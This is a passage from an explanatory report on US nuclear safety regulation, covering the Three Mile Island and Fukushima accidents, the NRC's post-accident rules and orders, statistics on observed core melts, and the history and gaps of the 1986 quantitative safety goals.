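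Experts also answer only the questions they are asked. NUREG-1150 described each plant as it was in about March 1988 and gave Peach Bottom one of the lowest core damage estimates, partly because good maintenance had made its emergency generators about ten times as reliable as average. Peach Bottom was not running at the time because the NRC had ordered it to shut down a year earlier, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

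## Accidents that happened: Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Operators' mistakes also played a central part in the first core melt at a large commercial plant, at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. At about 4 a.m. the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down within seconds, as designed. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Coolant escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

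Emergency pumps started automatically. But steam in the reactor pushed water up into the pressurizer, a tank whose level the operators used to judge how much water the whole system held. No instrument measured the level in the reactor vessel. The operators saw a high reading and cut back the flow from the emergency pumps, as the crew at Davis-Besse had done in 1977. The top of the core was dry in less than two hours. About half of the fuel melted before the operators got enough water back into the vessel. About 20 tons of molten fuel flowed to the bottom of the vessel, but the vessel and the containment both held.

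The two main inquiries into the Three Mile Island accident finished by January 1980, before anyone knew how badly the core had melted. In 1982 engineers lowered a camera into the vessel and found a hole about five feet deep where the top of the core should have been.

### What the earlier evidence had predicted

The rules for design-basis accidents failed this test most clearly. Reviewers had checked that the plant could survive a break in its largest pipe, and the leak at Three Mile Island was far smaller. But they had assumed only one equipment failure beyond the initial accident. In the actual accident, a relief valve stuck open, someone had left valves closed in the backup water supply to the steam generators, and the operators then throttled pumps that were working properly.

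The accident at Three Mile Island hardly tested the findings of the cooling experiments. Less than four months earlier, LOFT's first nuclear test had shown that emergency water would cool a core after a large break, and nothing in the accident contradicted that. The plant's pumps could have kept its core covered, but operators could turn them down, and the experiments had not included operators' actions.

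Some of the calculations used in licensing were much too optimistic about this accident, and others were much too pessimistic.

| Quantity | Licensing assumption | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Cladding that reacts with steam to make hydrogen | No more than 1 percent | About 45 percent |
| Iodine-131 that escapes from the plant | About 17,000 curies in the first day | About 15 curies in total |

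The iodine figure in the middle column comes from applying the 1962 siting calculation to a reactor of this size (about 2,770 megawatts of heat). The actual release was about a thousandth of that figure, even though the core melted much as the calculation assumed.

Most of the missing iodine had stayed in the water. In December 1980 a federal oversight committee wrote to President Carter asking for quick research on the question. According to the NRC, a review published in June 1981 concluded that iodine would mostly combine with cesium in accidents of this kind. Cesium iodide dissolves readily in water, but the siting calculation treated the iodine that mattered as airborne. This was evidence that the assumed release was too high for a wet accident in an intact building, but it did not help predict what would escape if the building failed. The NRC did not publish an alternative set of release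 assumptions for licensing until 1995.

The Reactor Safety Study did better than the design rules in one respect, because Rasmussen's team had ranked small losses of coolant among the most likely causes of a core melt. Its estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years is harder to defend. American plants had run for about 430 reactor-years in the decade to 1979, so the estimate implies about a 2 percent chance of at least one melt in that time. The most pessimistic end of the team's range, one in 4,000, implies about 10 percent. A single accident cannot prove an estimate wrong, but Three Mile Island fits the Lewis committee's complaint that the range was too narrow.

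The team had also studied a different kind of plant, Surry, whose reactors came from Westinghouse. The Babcock & Wilcox steam generators at Three Mile Island held much less water, so an interruption in their supply raised the reactor's pressure sooner and opened the relief valve more often, giving it more chances to stick. Lewis and colleagues had objected in 1978 to applying the results from two plants to all the others because of differences like this one.

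### The inquiries and the licensing pause

Two weeks after the accident, Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the basic problems were with people and organizations more than with equipment. The operators had made serious mistakes, but their training was poor, their procedures were confusing, and they faced too many alarms at once. The commission blamed a widespread belief that plants were already safe enough. It also found no evidence that anyone had systematically considered whether older plants needed improvement. Its recommendations included continuing studies of the probabilities and consequences of accidents, including meltdowns.

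The NRC's own inquiry, under Mitchell Rogovin, reached many of the same conclusions. It found that designers had not been required to analyze some important accidents, and that attention to human factors in design reviews was "grossly inadequate". Regulators had also left key systems out of the "safety-related" class, which has the strictest standards. Both inquiries recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the commission and gave its chairman more power.

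After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stopped issuing operating licenses while it decided what to change. Nine months later it had a draft action plan, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) found comprehensive but "not selective". The committee complained that the long list diluted the important items and set no priorities, so the committee could not say which items the NRC should finish before licensing resumed. The commissioners eventually approved only some of the items. In June 1980 they set out the requirements for applicants, and that August they granted the first full-power license since the accident.

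In a December 1979 letter, the ACRS warned against preparing only for a repeat of Three Mile Island and said that other potentially important causes of reactor accidents deserved priority too. It asked for another look at whether a serious radioactive release from one reactor would prevent crews from keeping neighboring reactors safely shut down. It also wanted the staff to consider what earthquakes might do to backup water supplies. Both concerns proved relevant at Fukushima in 2011.

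### Hydrogen and evacuation

About ten hours into the Three Mile Island accident, hydrogen burned inside the containment and raised the pressure by about 28 pounds per square inch. The building could withstand roughly twice that. Many other containments were smaller or weaker, and nobody had designed them for so much hydrogen, because the emergency cooling rule assumed that hardly any would form.

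The hydrogen rule was the NRC's first significant requirement for limiting the harm from a severe accident. Owners of boiling-water reactors with the compact Mark I and Mark II containments had to fill them with nitrogen so that hydrogen could not burn. The larger Mark III containments and ice-condenser containments needed igniters to burn off the hydrogen. The NRC exempted pressurized-water reactors with large dry containments, like the one at Three Mile Island, because of their volume. The rule was easy to justify because any accident that exposed hot cladding to steam would make hydrogen, regardless of how the core overheated.

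In 1975 the ACRS complained that nobody had developed an adequate range of accident scenarios for emergency planning. The following year, state radiation officials asked the NRC to name the most severe accident that local agencies should prepare for. A joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency answered in December 1978, three months before Three Mile Island. It declined to choose a single accident and instead examined a range, including the severe release categories from the Reactor Safety Study, to work out how far and how soon radiation might spread. It recommended planning to protect people from the radioactive cloud within about 10 miles of a plant, and to protect food and water within about 50.

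A month later the NRC withdrew its support for the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of overall risk. This only partly weakened the basis for the planning zones, because emergency planners need to know how far radiation would reach if a core melted, which does not depend on how often cores melt. But planners still relied on the study's account of what would escape from the containment, and the Lewis committee had criticized parts of that too.

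During the Three Mile Island accident, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. Around 140,000 people left, most without official advice to do so. The accident never required a general evacuation, but it showed that existing emergency plans were inadequate. In 1980 the NRC adopted a rule requiring new plants to have a satisfactory emergency plan before they could be licensed, and it gave existing plants until April 1981 to produce one. For the first time, owners had to prepare in detail for an accident that the design rules treated as too improbable to consider.

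### The rule that the NRC abandoned

In October 1980 the NRC announced that it was considering a much broader change. It asked how far plants should be able to cope with accidents beyond the design basis, including those that badly damaged the core. Depending on what the NRC decided, owners might have had to redesign containments or add safety systems. The industry set up its own research program to argue its side.

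The agency's enthusiasm for generic rulemaking did not last. A draft of the NRC's *Proposed Commission Policy Statement on Severe Accidents* (1983) described a new approach to replace "unfocused, long-term generic rulemaking." By then the NRC had ordered the most obvious changes, such as those for hydrogen and emergency planning. Serious weaknesses also differed from one plant to the next, so a single rule would have missed many of them and required expensive equipment at plants that gained little from it.

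In August 1985 the commission withdrew the 1980 proposal. It concluded from the available information that existing plants posed "no undue risk" and that it had no basis for immediate new requirements. It decided instead to look for weaknesses plant by plant, which led to the individual plant examinations of 1988.

The argument for searching plant by plant was good, but the finding of no undue risk was more doubtful. That finding had legal consequences because "no undue risk" means the same as adequate protection. Once the commission had made it, any further protection against severe accidents at an existing plant ordinarily had to pass the cost test in the backfit rule, which the commission adopted the same year.

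Estimates at the time suggested that core melts were a real possibility. In 1983 the NRC's research director put the average of published risk assessments at about one severe core damage accident in 3,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 100 reactors would have had roughly an even chance of such an accident within 20 years. The commission could still believe the public was safe only if containments would usually hold, and the expert panels of the late 1980s were divided on whether they would in some designs.

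In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), a federal appeals court held that the policy statement was not enough to excuse the NRC from its duty under environmental law to consider design changes that would reduce the harm from severe accidents. The commission was stricter with new designs from the start. It wanted a risk assessment of each one, and in 1990 it approved a goal that the containment should fail in no more than one core melt in ten, with an equivalent engineering test as an alternative. Designers of new plants also had to assume that all of the cladding around the fuel would react with steam.

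### One wave

Fukushima Daiichi, on the northeast coast of Japan, had six boiling-water reactors. Three were running on March 11, 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck offshore. They shut down, the earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 meters high flooded the site, where Units 1 to 4 stood 10 meters above sea level.

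Only one of the site's 13 emergency generators kept supplying power. Seawater flooded most of the others, along with the pumps that cooled them. Some generators were air-cooled and did not need those pumps. Two of these stood above the basements and survived the water, but the electrical panels that distributed their power did not. The flood also ruined batteries that ran instruments and valves. Units 5 and 6 shared the one working generator, and their fuel stayed intact. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted over the next few days.

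This was common-cause failure on a scale that few analyses had allowed for. Because one flood could disable 12 generators, the risk depended far more on how often the sea would rise that high than on the reliability of each generator. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 meters. Sediment on the coast suggested that very large tsunamis came perhaps once in a thousand years, and in 2008 the company's calculations had produced a wave of more than 15 meters. Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan*, attribute the postponement of countermeasures that year to a complacent belief that a plant was safe if it met the rules.

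For decades, American risk analysts had listed the loss of all AC power among the leading causes of core damage, especially at boiling-water reactors. But they had mostly assumed it would affect one reactor and last for hours. At Fukushima it affected several reactors at once and lasted more than a week, and the wreckage and radiation from each reactor hampered work on the next. The ACRS had raised that danger in 1979. As at Three Mile Island, analysts had identified the right kind of accident but badly misjudged its likelihood or scale.

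Fukushima also tested the reasoning behind the hydrogen rule. The damaged reactors had Mark I containments filled with nitrogen, as American Mark I containments are, and no hydrogen exploded inside them. Hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings, which contained ordinary air, and three of those buildings exploded. One belonged to Unit 4, which had no fuel in its reactor. The hydrogen there had come from Unit 3 through shared ventilation pipes.

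Radiation from the Fukushima accident did limited direct harm to people's health, but the contamination forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, many for years. Zheng and colleagues argue that measures of safety based on radiation deaths miss most of the damage from such an accident.

### The task force

The NRC had to decide whether American plants were still adequately protected. On March 23, 2011, its chairman ordered a review by a small group of senior staff, the Near-Term Task Force. In July the group reported that continued operation posed no imminent risk, and it made 12 recommendations.

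The first recommendation was the most ambitious. The task force wanted a "logical, systematic, and coherent" framework for adequate protection that balanced defense in depth against estimates of risk. The NRC had dealt with accidents beyond the design basis through what the task force called a patchwork of rules, orders and voluntary industry programs. The task force proposed an "extended" design basis that would bring the important requirements together and treat them as essential to adequate protection. This would have reopened the commission's 1985 decision on such accidents.

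The commissioners separated this recommendation from the others in August 2011 so that it would not delay them. They later told the staff to reconsider it together with the work of a second group, led by Commissioner George Apostolakis. That group had proposed a "design-enhancement category" for accidents beyond the design basis, in which the NRC would set requirements according to risk and consider cost. The two proposals were in tension because the NRC may not consider cost when it secures adequate protection. According to the NRC, the commission eventually decided against moving to a more fully integrated framework, so the existing patchwork of requirements remained, with some additions.

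There were reasons to keep the existing framework, since a new one would have taken years and companies and courts understood the old one. But the decision also meant that the NRC went on deciding one requirement at a time and never said in general terms which severe accidents a plant must be able to survive to count as adequately protected.

### The orders and their legal basis

In December 2011 the commissioners told their staff that it was "premature" to act on the premise of redefining adequate protection without a fully developed justification. But they acted on that premise for two of the three orders the agency issued on March 12, 2012. A fourth order replaced one of them in 2013.

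| Order | Requirement | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| EA-12-049 | Keep fuel cool and containments intact after an extreme natural event | Adequate protection |
| EA-12-050 | Reliable vents for Mark I and II containments | Adequate protection |
| EA-12-051 | Gauges for the water level in spent fuel pools | Exemption from the backfit rule |
| EA-13-109 | Vents that still work after core damage | Substantial safety gain that justifies its cost |

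The most important order, EA-12-049 on mitigation strategies, required every owner to plan a response in three stages. At first, the plant relies on installed equipment. Crews then bring out portable pumps and generators stored on the site, and finally they get outside help that can continue indefinitely. The industry keeps more portable equipment at two national centers. All operating reactors complied by June 2018.

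After Fukushima, the order sensibly required plants to be able to cope without power, since analysts can't list every event that might disable it. By relying on adequate protection, the commission also avoided having to show that the equipment was worth its cost. That calculation would have depended on estimates of how often extreme floods and earthquakes occur, which Fukushima had given people particular reason to distrust.

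The pool gauges had a weaker justification. During the accident, officials in Washington wrongly believed that the pool at Unit 4 had lost its water, and better instruments would have prevented this mistake. But the ACRS wanted the NRC to reconsider the urgency of the gauges and, before setting schedules, to estimate how much the pools contributed to a plant's total risk. The commission neither declared the gauges necessary for adequate protection nor showed that they passed the cost test, and instead exempted the order from its own rule. According to Zheng and colleagues, the 2013 order on vents did rest on a comparison of costs and benefits.

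### The vote of 2019

In 2012 the NRC also asked every plant owner to use current methods to recalculate the flood and earthquake hazards at its site. Many plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and at some of them the new estimates were worse than the original design had assumed. Several owners added flood barriers, watertight doors or stronger supports.

In December 2016 the staff sent the commissioners a draft rule to make the temporary orders permanent. The draft would have required owners' strategies to deal with the recalculated hazards, but on January 24, 2019, the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The final rule, section 50.155, requires reasonable protection of the emergency equipment against natural events as severe as those assumed in the plant's original design basis.

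The majority, Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright, decided that a general requirement to address the new hazards was not necessary for adequate protection, and that the NRC could act case by case where a plant needed more. Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran objected that the rule let owners prepare for outdated hazards instead of those their plants faced according to current science.

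In the majority's favor, many plants had already checked their strategies against the new estimates, and the staff were reviewing the rest. But the dissenters had the better argument about the rule itself, because its purpose is to protect a plant from events worse than its designers assumed, and portable pumps are little use if the flood that disables the main equipment also carries them away. The decision also shifted the burden of proof from plant owners to the NRC. The staff's draft would have required an owner facing a higher flood to show that its strategy still worked, whereas the final rule requires the NRC to show that the particular plant lacks adequate protection or that the change is worth its cost.

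### Counting core melts

By late 2026 the world's power reactors had run for about 21,000 reactor-years. Five large cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and three at Fukushima. This is about one melted core per 4,200 reactor-years. According to Zheng and colleagues, regulators around the world commonly use a core damage frequency of one per 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark for existing plants. The observed rate appears to be more than twice that benchmark, but the comparison depends on what one counts.

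| Reactors and accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five melted cores | 5 | 21,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Same, with Fukushima as one event | 3 | 21,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Light-water reactors only | 4 | 16,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Same, with Fukushima as one event | 2 | 16,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| All five, plus three partial melts | 8 | 21,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

*Reactor-years are approximate. The partial melts are Fermi 1 in 1966 and two at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980.*

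People who think the benchmark is about right usually count Fukushima as one event, which brings the total to three. At one melt per 10,000 reactor-years, about two would be expected in 21,000 reactor-years. If accidents are independent, the chance of three or more is about 35 percent, so three is unremarkable. Counting the three Fukushima melts separately brings the total to five, and the chance of five or more is only about 6 percent. But those three melts were not independent, so the 6 percent figure exaggerates the evidence against the benchmark.

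Fukushima should count as one event when judging how much evidence there is, but as three meltdowns when estimating how often a given reactor melts, because all three cores melted and each reactor contributed its own years to the total. The best estimate of the average frequency is therefore still one in 4,200 reactor-years, though the uncertainty is wide because there have been only three separate events. The usual 95 percent range for three events runs from about one in 34,000 reactor-years to one in 2,400, which includes the benchmark.

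Whether to pool different designs is a separate dispute. Chernobyl's reactor could surge in power as its cooling water boiled, and it had no Western-style containment, so an American regulator has good reason to leave it out. But a fair count must then also leave out the operating years of the other designs, and the result for light-water reactors hardly changes. Someone could go further and exclude Fukushima because American plants face smaller tsunamis, then Three Mile Island because operators now have better training. Each exclusion sounds reasonable, but together they leave no accidents in the record. EPRI had made the same kind of argument about failed relays in the 1970s.

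Some evidence suggests that the industry has learned. Two of the three events came in the first 4,000 reactor-years, up to and including Chernobyl, and only one in the 17,000 since. If the risk had never changed, there would be about a one in ten chance of at least two of the three events falling that early. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because drawing the dividing line just after an accident makes the later period look safer. The improvement is also smaller if melted cores are counted instead of events, with the rate falling from one in 2,000 reactor-years to one in 5,700.

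The record since Fukushima is too short to show whether the new equipment has helped. Reactors have run for about 6,500 reactor-years since then without a core melt, but the chance of that would have been about 40 percent even at the old average of one core-melt event per 7,000 reactor-years. American plants have run for roughly 4,600 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another melt. By the rule of three, that puts their core melt frequency below about one in 1,500 reactor-years, which is far from enough to show a frequency of one in 10,000.

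Anyone who believes that today's plants are safer than the benchmark is therefore relying mainly on risk assessments. Zheng and colleagues report that Japanese utilities now calculate core damage frequencies between one in a million and one in 100,000 per reactor-year. For particular external events, such as earthquakes and tsunamis, some estimates are as low as one in 10 billion. Japan has strengthened its plants considerably since 2011, so lower figures are to be expected. But Zheng and colleagues also warn that owners may adjust their models, consciously or not, to meet a numerical target, and that the Japanese regulator does not rigorously verify the results.

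## The quantitative safety goals

The benchmark of one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years came from the NRC's attempt to quantify "how safe is safe enough". The work took most of the 1980s and ended in a policy statement in August 1986. The commission called its numbers goals and has since said explicitly that they are not limits, so a plant does not lose its license for missing one.

### Farmer's curve and the ACRS's pairs of numbers

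In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging reactors by how often accidents of different sizes could happen. He measured an accident's size by the curies of iodine-131 it released, and his curve of acceptable frequencies sloped downward as releases grew larger. Designers no longer had to sort accidents into credible and incredible, since even a very large release had some acceptable frequency. But a plant could pass with a hundred different possible accidents, each just under the curve, even though their combined risk was high.

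American regulators first tried single numerical targets. In 1973 the AEC staff set a target of one serious accident in a million reactor-years, defining a serious accident as any that exceeded the siting rule's dose limits. In 1976 the ACRS offered Congress the same frequency as an interim criterion, but for a much worse accident, comparable to the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner.

After Three Mile Island, the ACRS urged the NRC to set numerical goals, and in October 1980 it sent the commissioners a trial scheme. According to the NRC's history of the goals, the scheme gave each kind of risk an upper limit that a plant must not exceed and a lower goal to aim for. For cancer deaths across the whole population, the limit was 10 and the goal was fewer than two for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more electricity than a 1,000-megawatt plant can generate in a year. Pollution from a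 coal plant was thought to kill between 10 and 200 people for the same amount of electricity, so the committee's limit equaled the low end of the range for coal.

The committee also gave extra weight to disasters by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000. Owners would have to reduce risk further where they could do so for less than $1 million per cancer death prevented, or $5 million per early death prevented.

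The committee's goal for the frequency of accidents that melt a large part of the core was one in 10,000 reactor-years. The committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that a plant did much better than this, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. It therefore added a separate limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release, so that a plant could not meet the goals just by preventing melts.

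The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed the same core melt figure in 1981. It wanted an accident as serious as Three Mile Island to happen only once in several decades across the fleet of reactors it expected. But it would have allowed a plant to add one in 100,000 to a neighbor's yearly risk of death, several times more than the NRC eventually accepted.

### The drafts and the policy of 1986

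The commission published a draft policy in February 1982 and a revised version in 1983 for a two-year trial. The drafts valued safety improvements in dollars per person-rem. One person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people.

| Element | 1982 draft | 1983 trial version | 1986 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths | 0.1 percent of other accident risk, within 1 mile | Same | Same |
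| Cancer deaths | 0.1 percent of other cancer risk, within 50 miles | Same | Same, within 10 miles |
| Large-scale core melt | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Same | Dropped |
| Value of avoiding one person-rem | $1,000, for improvements beyond the guidelines | $1,000, mainly where a plant misses an objective | Dropped |
| Risk to society "as low as reasonably achievable" | Included | Dropped | Absent |
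| Large release | None | None | Less than 1 in a million per reactor-year, for further study |

During the trial, the staff compared a few past decisions with the decisions the goals would have led to. The two mostly agreed, but the result depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty, so the comparison was a weak test. The commission barred the use of the goals in licensing while the trial lasted.

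The 1986 policy has two qualitative goals. The first is that nuclear plants should impose "no significant additional risk to life and health" on any individual. The second is that their risks to society should be "comparable to or less than" those of other viable ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

Two quantitative health objectives measure whether plants achieve these goals:

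- For an average person within a mile of the plant's boundary, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of early death from all other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.
- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

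The commission chose 0.1 percent because it thought people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry about a risk that small. It added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant, so the figure is a judgment about what people should tolerate. In a proposed revision of the policy, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2001) insisted that the commission was discussing "acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths".

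The commission replaced the core melt objective with a promise to pursue "reasonable assurance" that no American plant would have an accident that severely damaged its core. This was a more demanding goal than the numerical objective. If 100 reactors each have a core melt frequency of one in 10,000 per year, the chance of at least one melt in 40 years is about one in three.

### Where the two numbers come from

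When the NRC turned the percentages into numbers, it took an American's risk of dying in an accident to be about 5 in 10,000 a year, and the risk of dying of cancer to be about 2 in 1,000:

0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million per year (early death)

0.001 × 2 in 1,000 = 2 in a million per year (fatal cancer)

Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) includes a fuller derivation.

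If 2,000 people live within a mile of a plant, ordinary accidents kill about one of them a year. The first objective allows reactor accidents to add one early death in 1,000 years. If 100,000 people live within 10 miles, about 200 die of cancer each year, and the second objective allows the plant to add one more every five years. No health survey could detect one extra death for every thousand cancer deaths, so analysts can check the objective only by calculation.

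### Core damage and early release as substitutes

Checking a plant directly against the health objectives requires a Level 3 PRA, which few owners had. In 1987 the ACRS proposed a hierarchy in which simpler engineering targets would stand in for the health objectives. In 1990 the commission agreed that a core damage frequency of one in 10,000, a number it had dropped four years earlier, was a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

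The second substitute is large early release frequency. EPRI introduced the term in 1995, and NRC staff adopted it in 1997 for a guide on changes to existing plants. They defined a large early release as a significant, unmitigated release that escapes before people nearby can evacuate effectively and could therefore cause early deaths or illness. Their guideline was one such release per 100,000 reactor-years. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, favored this measure because it avoids the uncertainties of a Level 3 PRA and depends on things the plant owner controls.

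Simple arithmetic relates the substitutes to the safety objectives. If a large early release gives the average person within a mile a 3 percent chance of early death, such releases must happen less than once in 60,000 reactor-years to keep that person's yearly risk below 5 in 10 million. The benchmark of one in 100,000 leaves a small margin. If a core damage accident gives the average person within 10 miles a 0.4 percent chance of fatal cancer, the cancer objective allows one such accident in 2,000 reactor-years. The benchmark of one in 10,000 is therefore five times stricter than that objective requires.

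The Surry plant in Virginia is an example of such a check. NUREG-1150 put the plant's mean core damage frequency from internal causes and loss of outside power at 40 per million reactor-years. Earthquakes add 25 per million using EPRI's hazard curves, or 120 per million using Livermore's original ones. The table uses the two percentages above and assumes that one core damage accident in ten causes a large early release. These three assumptions are illustrative, and the totals exclude fires.

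| Yearly frequency or risk, per million | Goal | Surry, EPRI earthquakes | Surry, Livermore earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 100 | 65 | 160 |
| Large early release | 10 | 6.5 | 16 |
| Early death, person within 1 mile | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Fatal cancer, person within 10 miles | 2 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Surry meets all four goals under EPRI's earthquake hazard curves. Under Livermore's curves, it misses both substitute goals but still meets both health objectives, one of them narrowly. The NRC considered the two sets of curves equally valid, so a regulator who treated the substitute goals as limits would have had to choose between two panels of earthquake experts to decide whether Surry could run.

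In 2001 the staff asked the commission to add both substitutes to the policy statement. The commission declined, preferring to wait for a larger revision. The policy has not changed since 1986, so it does not include the numbers that engineers use most often.

### The large release that nobody could define

The 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large." In 1989 the staff suggested counting any release that could cause one early death outside the plant. The commission wanted a definition based on the release itself, not on the features of a particular site, so the staff tried to calculate how much radioactive material could kill someone if released at a representative site.

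The commission's staff found that the large-release guideline would be far stricter than the health objectives. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, and a release just big enough to qualify as large kills one of them. If this happens once in a million years, each resident's risk is one in a billion a year, 500 times lower than the objective for early deaths. In 1990 the commission had thought the guideline was stricter by no more than a factor of ten. By 1993 the staff estimated the difference at several orders of magnitude, whatever definition of a large release they used.

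The ACRS pointed out that a large-release guideline would either replace the health objectives with something stricter or, if the staff adjusted it to match them, add nothing. The commission ended the work in June 1993. The NRC (1998) raised the possibility of deleting the guideline from the policy, but the commission never revised the policy, so the guideline is still there.

Other countries define a large release by the amount of radioactive material released. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) reports that Japan, South Korea and Romania aim for less than one release of more than 100 terabecquerels (about 2,700 curies) of cesium-137 per million reactor-years, and that Canada does so for new plants. Cesium-137 can make land uninhabitable for decades, so this definition addresses harm that early deaths do not measure. The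 NRC had difficulty because it tried to define a large release by the deaths it would cause, which the health objectives already covered.

### Goals and adequate protection

In 1989 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted the commission to judge its regulations by the goals and to keep judging each plant by its compliance with those regulations. The committee understood that the staff instead saw the goals as an "aspirational objective which would be sought but not necessarily reached". In 1990 the commission refused to formally link the goals to adequate protection.

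Uncertainty was a good reason not to license individual plants on the basis of their risk estimates, as the Surry example suggests, but a weaker reason to reject the committee's plan. Errors specific to one plant partly cancel out when regulators consider a hundred plants together. Errors common to every risk assessment, such as a missing accident sequence, do not cancel, but the commission could have allowed for them by requiring the plants as a group to do better than the goals. It had already noted that the plants it sampled appeared to do so.

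In practice, the goals restrain the regulator more than the owners. The commission told its staff in 1990 that the goals were guidance on "how far to go when proposing safety enhancements". When the staff consider a backfit not needed for adequate protection, they usually first check how much it would reduce core damage frequency. They treat a reduction of one in 10,000 or more as clearly substantial. A plant whose frequency is already below one in 10,000 cannot achieve a reduction that large, although a smaller one may still count as substantial.

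In 1996 the ACRS recommended that the NRC also use the goals to derive guidelines for decisions about individual plants, and in 1998 it returned to the idea of an upper limit. The NRC would act immediately if a plant's risk was above the limit, weigh costs and benefits if it was between the limit and the goal, and do nothing if it was below the goal. Travers replied that the backfit rule already created three such regions. It did, but the boundary of the first region is adequate protection, which is not defined numerically. The committee's numerical limit would have let outsiders see how close a plant was to that boundary.

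### What the goals do not count

The most serious omission is contaminated land. Most of the harm at Fukushima came from contamination rather than radiation deaths, so accidents like it could be fairly frequent and still meet the health objectives. Large early release frequency also omits contaminated land, because a release that starts after everyone nearby has left does not count, however much land it contaminates. Moving people off contaminated land reduces the cancer risk that the second objective measures, so the calculated risk can fall when more families lose their homes.

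The NRC has considered several times how to treat land contamination and economic harm from accidents. In 2000 its staff advised against a goal for land contamination because the models for predicting it were too weak. After Fukushima, most members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted to explore changes to how the regulations treated economic harm, while three preferred to improve the existing guidance for cost-benefit analysis. In March 2013 the commission chose to improve the guidance, and said economic consequences should not have the same regulatory status as adequate protection.

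Cost-benefit analysis counts property damage, as defenders of the policy can point out, but it matters only when the NRC is considering a particular change. They can also argue that the core damage benchmark reduces every kind of harm from a meltdown, but the benchmark does not distinguish between a meltdown that stays inside the containment and one that forces a province to evacuate. Weak models are a reason to set a rough goal with wide margins, as other countries have done with cesium, rather than no goal.

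The health objectives also measure risk to an average individual, so they don't reflect the total harm. A plant that just meets the cancer objective would be expected to cause one death a century if 5,000 people live within 10 miles, and one a year if 500,000 do. When the commission reduced the radius from 50 miles to 10, it made the objective stricter, because distant people with small doses no longer lowered the average, but it also stopped counting the harm to those people. The goal for society as a whole still has no numerical objective of its own, although total harm has some influence on the NRC's decisions through its cost-benefit analyses, which add up doses out to 50 miles, and its siting rules, which favor thinly populated areas.

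Sites with several reactors raise a similar problem, because the substitutes apply to each reactor separately. A site with four reactors that each just meet the core damage benchmark would have a meltdown every 2,500 years on average. Regulators could account for this by adding the reactors' risks together, as Britain does when it calculates the risk of death for a whole site. The sum is accurate only if each reactor's estimate includes the chance that an accident at another reactor on the site will disable it, which few risk assessments included before Fukushima.

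Critics also object that the policy uses mean estimates. Suppose engineers know that one plant's core damage frequency is 50 per million. At a second plant, they think it is probably 5 per million, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it is 455. Both plants have a mean of 50 per million, so the expected number of accidents is the same. The mean is the right measure for comparing expected harm, and it takes into account the chance that the second plant's frequency is high. But it does not show that research could reveal the second plant to be either very safe or quite dangerous. In March 1986, while the policy was still in preparation, the ACRS complained that the staff's proposals lacked guidance on how to use such uncertainties in a decision. The final version, issued that August, called for analysts to quantify uncertainties where they reasonably could, but left decision-makers to judge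 how much confidence the estimates deserved.

The policy excludes some risks, including sabotage, because nobody knew how to estimate them. In 1987 the ACRS wanted a separate objective for how well a plant was operated, which the committee thought essential but could not yet define. The commission agreed that good operation was vital and told its own staff to treat the quality of operation as a major uncertainty.

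### Countries with limits

Gordon and colleagues surveyed the numerical criteria that other countries use. Some are formal limits and others are objectives, as in the United States.

| Country | Measure | Limit or upper level | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Core damage, per reactor-year | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Switzerland, existing plants | Core damage, per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
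| Finland | Core damage, per reactor-year | 1 in 100,000 (new plants) | 1 in 100,000 (existing plants) |
| Hungary | Core damage, per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 (existing), 1 in 100,000 (new) | None listed |
| United Kingdom | Death of a person off the site, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

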